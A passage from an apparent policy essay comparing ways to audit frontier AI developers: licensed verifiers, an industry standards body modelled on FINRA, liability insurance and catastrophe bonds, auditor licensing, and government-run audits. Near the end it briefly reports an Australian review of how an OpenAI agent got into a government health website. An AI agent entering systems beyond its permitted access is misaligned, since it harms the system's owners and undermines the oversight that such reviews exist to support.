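Two verifiers would probably both have clean records after ten years, even if one had allowed twice as much risk as the other. The government would therefore have to inspect verifiers' work, as the PCAOB does with company auditors. It could also assign verifiers to developers. Verifiers would then have less reason to compete on leniency, but also less reason to compete on price and quality.

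Connecticut was the first to act. According to AI Frontiers, a law passed there in spring 2026 creates a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

The federal bill has not advanced as far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said Congress could combine it with related bills.

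### An industry body on the model of FINRA

Demis Hassabis based his July 2026 proposal for a testing body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join. FINRA can fine or expel its members, while the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* describes Hassabis's version as a partnership that the government would oversee and the industry would fund. Its staff would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Hassabis says the industry would have to supply most of the money so that the body could attract talented staff and pay for large-scale testing. This is his strongest argument, since a government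 laboratory would struggle to match METR's salaries.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) soon reported that the three companies now intended to go ahead without government oversight, an important part of the earlier plan, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

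Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers are still undecided. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't get enough support inside the Trump administration.

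Without government oversight, the new authority would resemble FINRA much less than its name suggests. A stockbroker whom FINRA expels generally can't keep selling to the public. If the authority failed Larkspur's model, Larkspur could leave and release the model anyway. The companies could also replace the authority's leaders if its standards became too expensive.

Smaller companies worry more that the authority would be too strict with them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If the authority required a $20 million test before release, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to abandon its model.

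Competition law is another obstacle. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust rules so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to delay dangerous models can look very similar to one that delays competition when viewed from outside.

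Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a FINRA-style body during the summer. If Meta stayed out, the body would not cover one of the main frontier developers.

On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles to AI companies and investors at Buckingham Palace. The most prominent technology figure behind them was Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they aren't designed to shape a future system of regulation.

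### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them hire licensed verifiers. If Larkspur's model caused damage, its insurer would have to pay, so the insurer would want to know how safe the model was before setting a premium. The insurer could hire its own auditor. Because the insurer would lose money if the audit were too lenient, this would remove the central conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors.

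An essay from the Institute for Law and AI adds an argument based on fire insurance. Suppose a fireproof roof costs $10,000, saves its owner $6,000 in expected losses, and saves the neighbours another $8,000 because fires spread less. The owner won't buy it. But an insurer that covers both the owner and the neighbours would save $14,000, so it could pay for the roof and still gain $4,000.

An insurer that covered several frontier developers might pay for research that made all of them safer. This works only if one insurer covers a large part of the industry. If every developer had a different insurer, each insurer would have little reason to fund such research, because most of the benefit would go to developers it didn't cover.

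The main objection is that insurers can't yet judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a way to check customers' security well enough to make them improve it.

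Early cyber insurers lacked data. An essay from the Institute for Law and AI explains that most companies kept cyberattacks quiet, so early policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents would therefore make AI insurance more useful.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. AIUC chose to sell cover for AI agents, but a legal requirement would have to bring in insurers that now want less exposure to AI.

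Losses from the worst disasters could also exceed what any insurer can pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but they lose some or all of their investment if a defined catastrophe happens. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover to get a licence.

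Suppose Larkspur issues a $500 million bond. If investors thought there was a 4% chance each year of losing all of it, they would want at least $20 million a year on top of ordinary interest. If they thought the chance was 2%, they would want at least $10 million. Larkspur could therefore save about $10 million a year by convincing them that its models were safer, and an audit by a firm known for strictness would be more convincing than one by a friendly firm. But investors have even less experience of AI catastrophes than insurers have, so the first prices would be largely guesses.

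As a smaller first step, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require any frontier developer selling to them to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. No country appears to require insurance from frontier developers in general.

### Training and codes for auditors

A professional code would make individual auditors answerable, whereas the other proposals mostly apply to organisations. Auditors would have to pass an exam and accept duties that their employers can't waive, and the profession could take away their right to practise if they signed a false report.

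A licensed auditor can refuse an improper request without having to win an argument about it. If a developer asks her to leave sixty names out of a report on who can access its model weights, she can reply that she would lose her licence. The rule would still apply after she changed jobs, which matters because evaluators and developers keep hiring from each other.

But a professional exam needs an agreed body of knowledge to test, and AI auditing doesn't have one yet. An early exam might test what is easy to mark, such as the names of international standards. It might also exclude a good hacker who never studied auditing.

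Training does not guarantee honesty either. In 2022 Ernst & Young paid $100 million to settle SEC charges after many of its accountants cheated on exams, including an ethics exam.

The first qualifications in AI auditing already exist. ISACA, an association of computer system auditors, launched one in 2025 for people who already have an audit qualification. It is aimed at auditors of ordinary companies that use AI, so holding it is little evidence that someone can find a hidden capability in a frontier model.

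### When governments do the audits

Governments do some audits themselves in other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, to determine when this happens. The regimes include those for aircraft safety approval, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software and the accounts of listed companies.

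An audit can be divided into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

Public bodies generally did more of the work when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, or a few companies dominated the market. These conditions all describe frontier AI fairly well.

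Stein and colleagues recommend that governments carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, could test models from the outside and check security and management. The United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for the government's part.

This is useful evidence about what governments do, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether public audits worked better than private ones. That omission matters because a public body can be officially responsible for an audit and still depend on the company for much of the work. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

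The best argument for government audits is that a developer can't fire a public agency, and the law can give the agency a right to enter the developer's premises. Agency staff with security clearances could also test AI models for weapons knowledge that private auditors aren't allowed to see.

A federal AI auditing agency would have a hard time finding staff, but political control may be a bigger problem. In September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" at the United Nations, according to Fladgate. The agency would answer to him or to someone he appointed. Because METR is private, it has no democratic mandate, but no president can dismiss its director. A law could give the agency's leaders fixed terms, though the courts or a later Congress might not protect those terms.

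In the United States, government testing is still voluntary. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release, but Scripps News reported in September that the White House hadn't published which models qualify or how the review works.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government said it would make frontier developers allow independent evaluations of their models and would propose a new regulator to enforce this with "significant penalties". It also released the findings of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law or start date yet, and the announcement doesn't settle which companies the rules would cover. Legislators will also have to decide whether developers may choose and pay the evaluators themselves.
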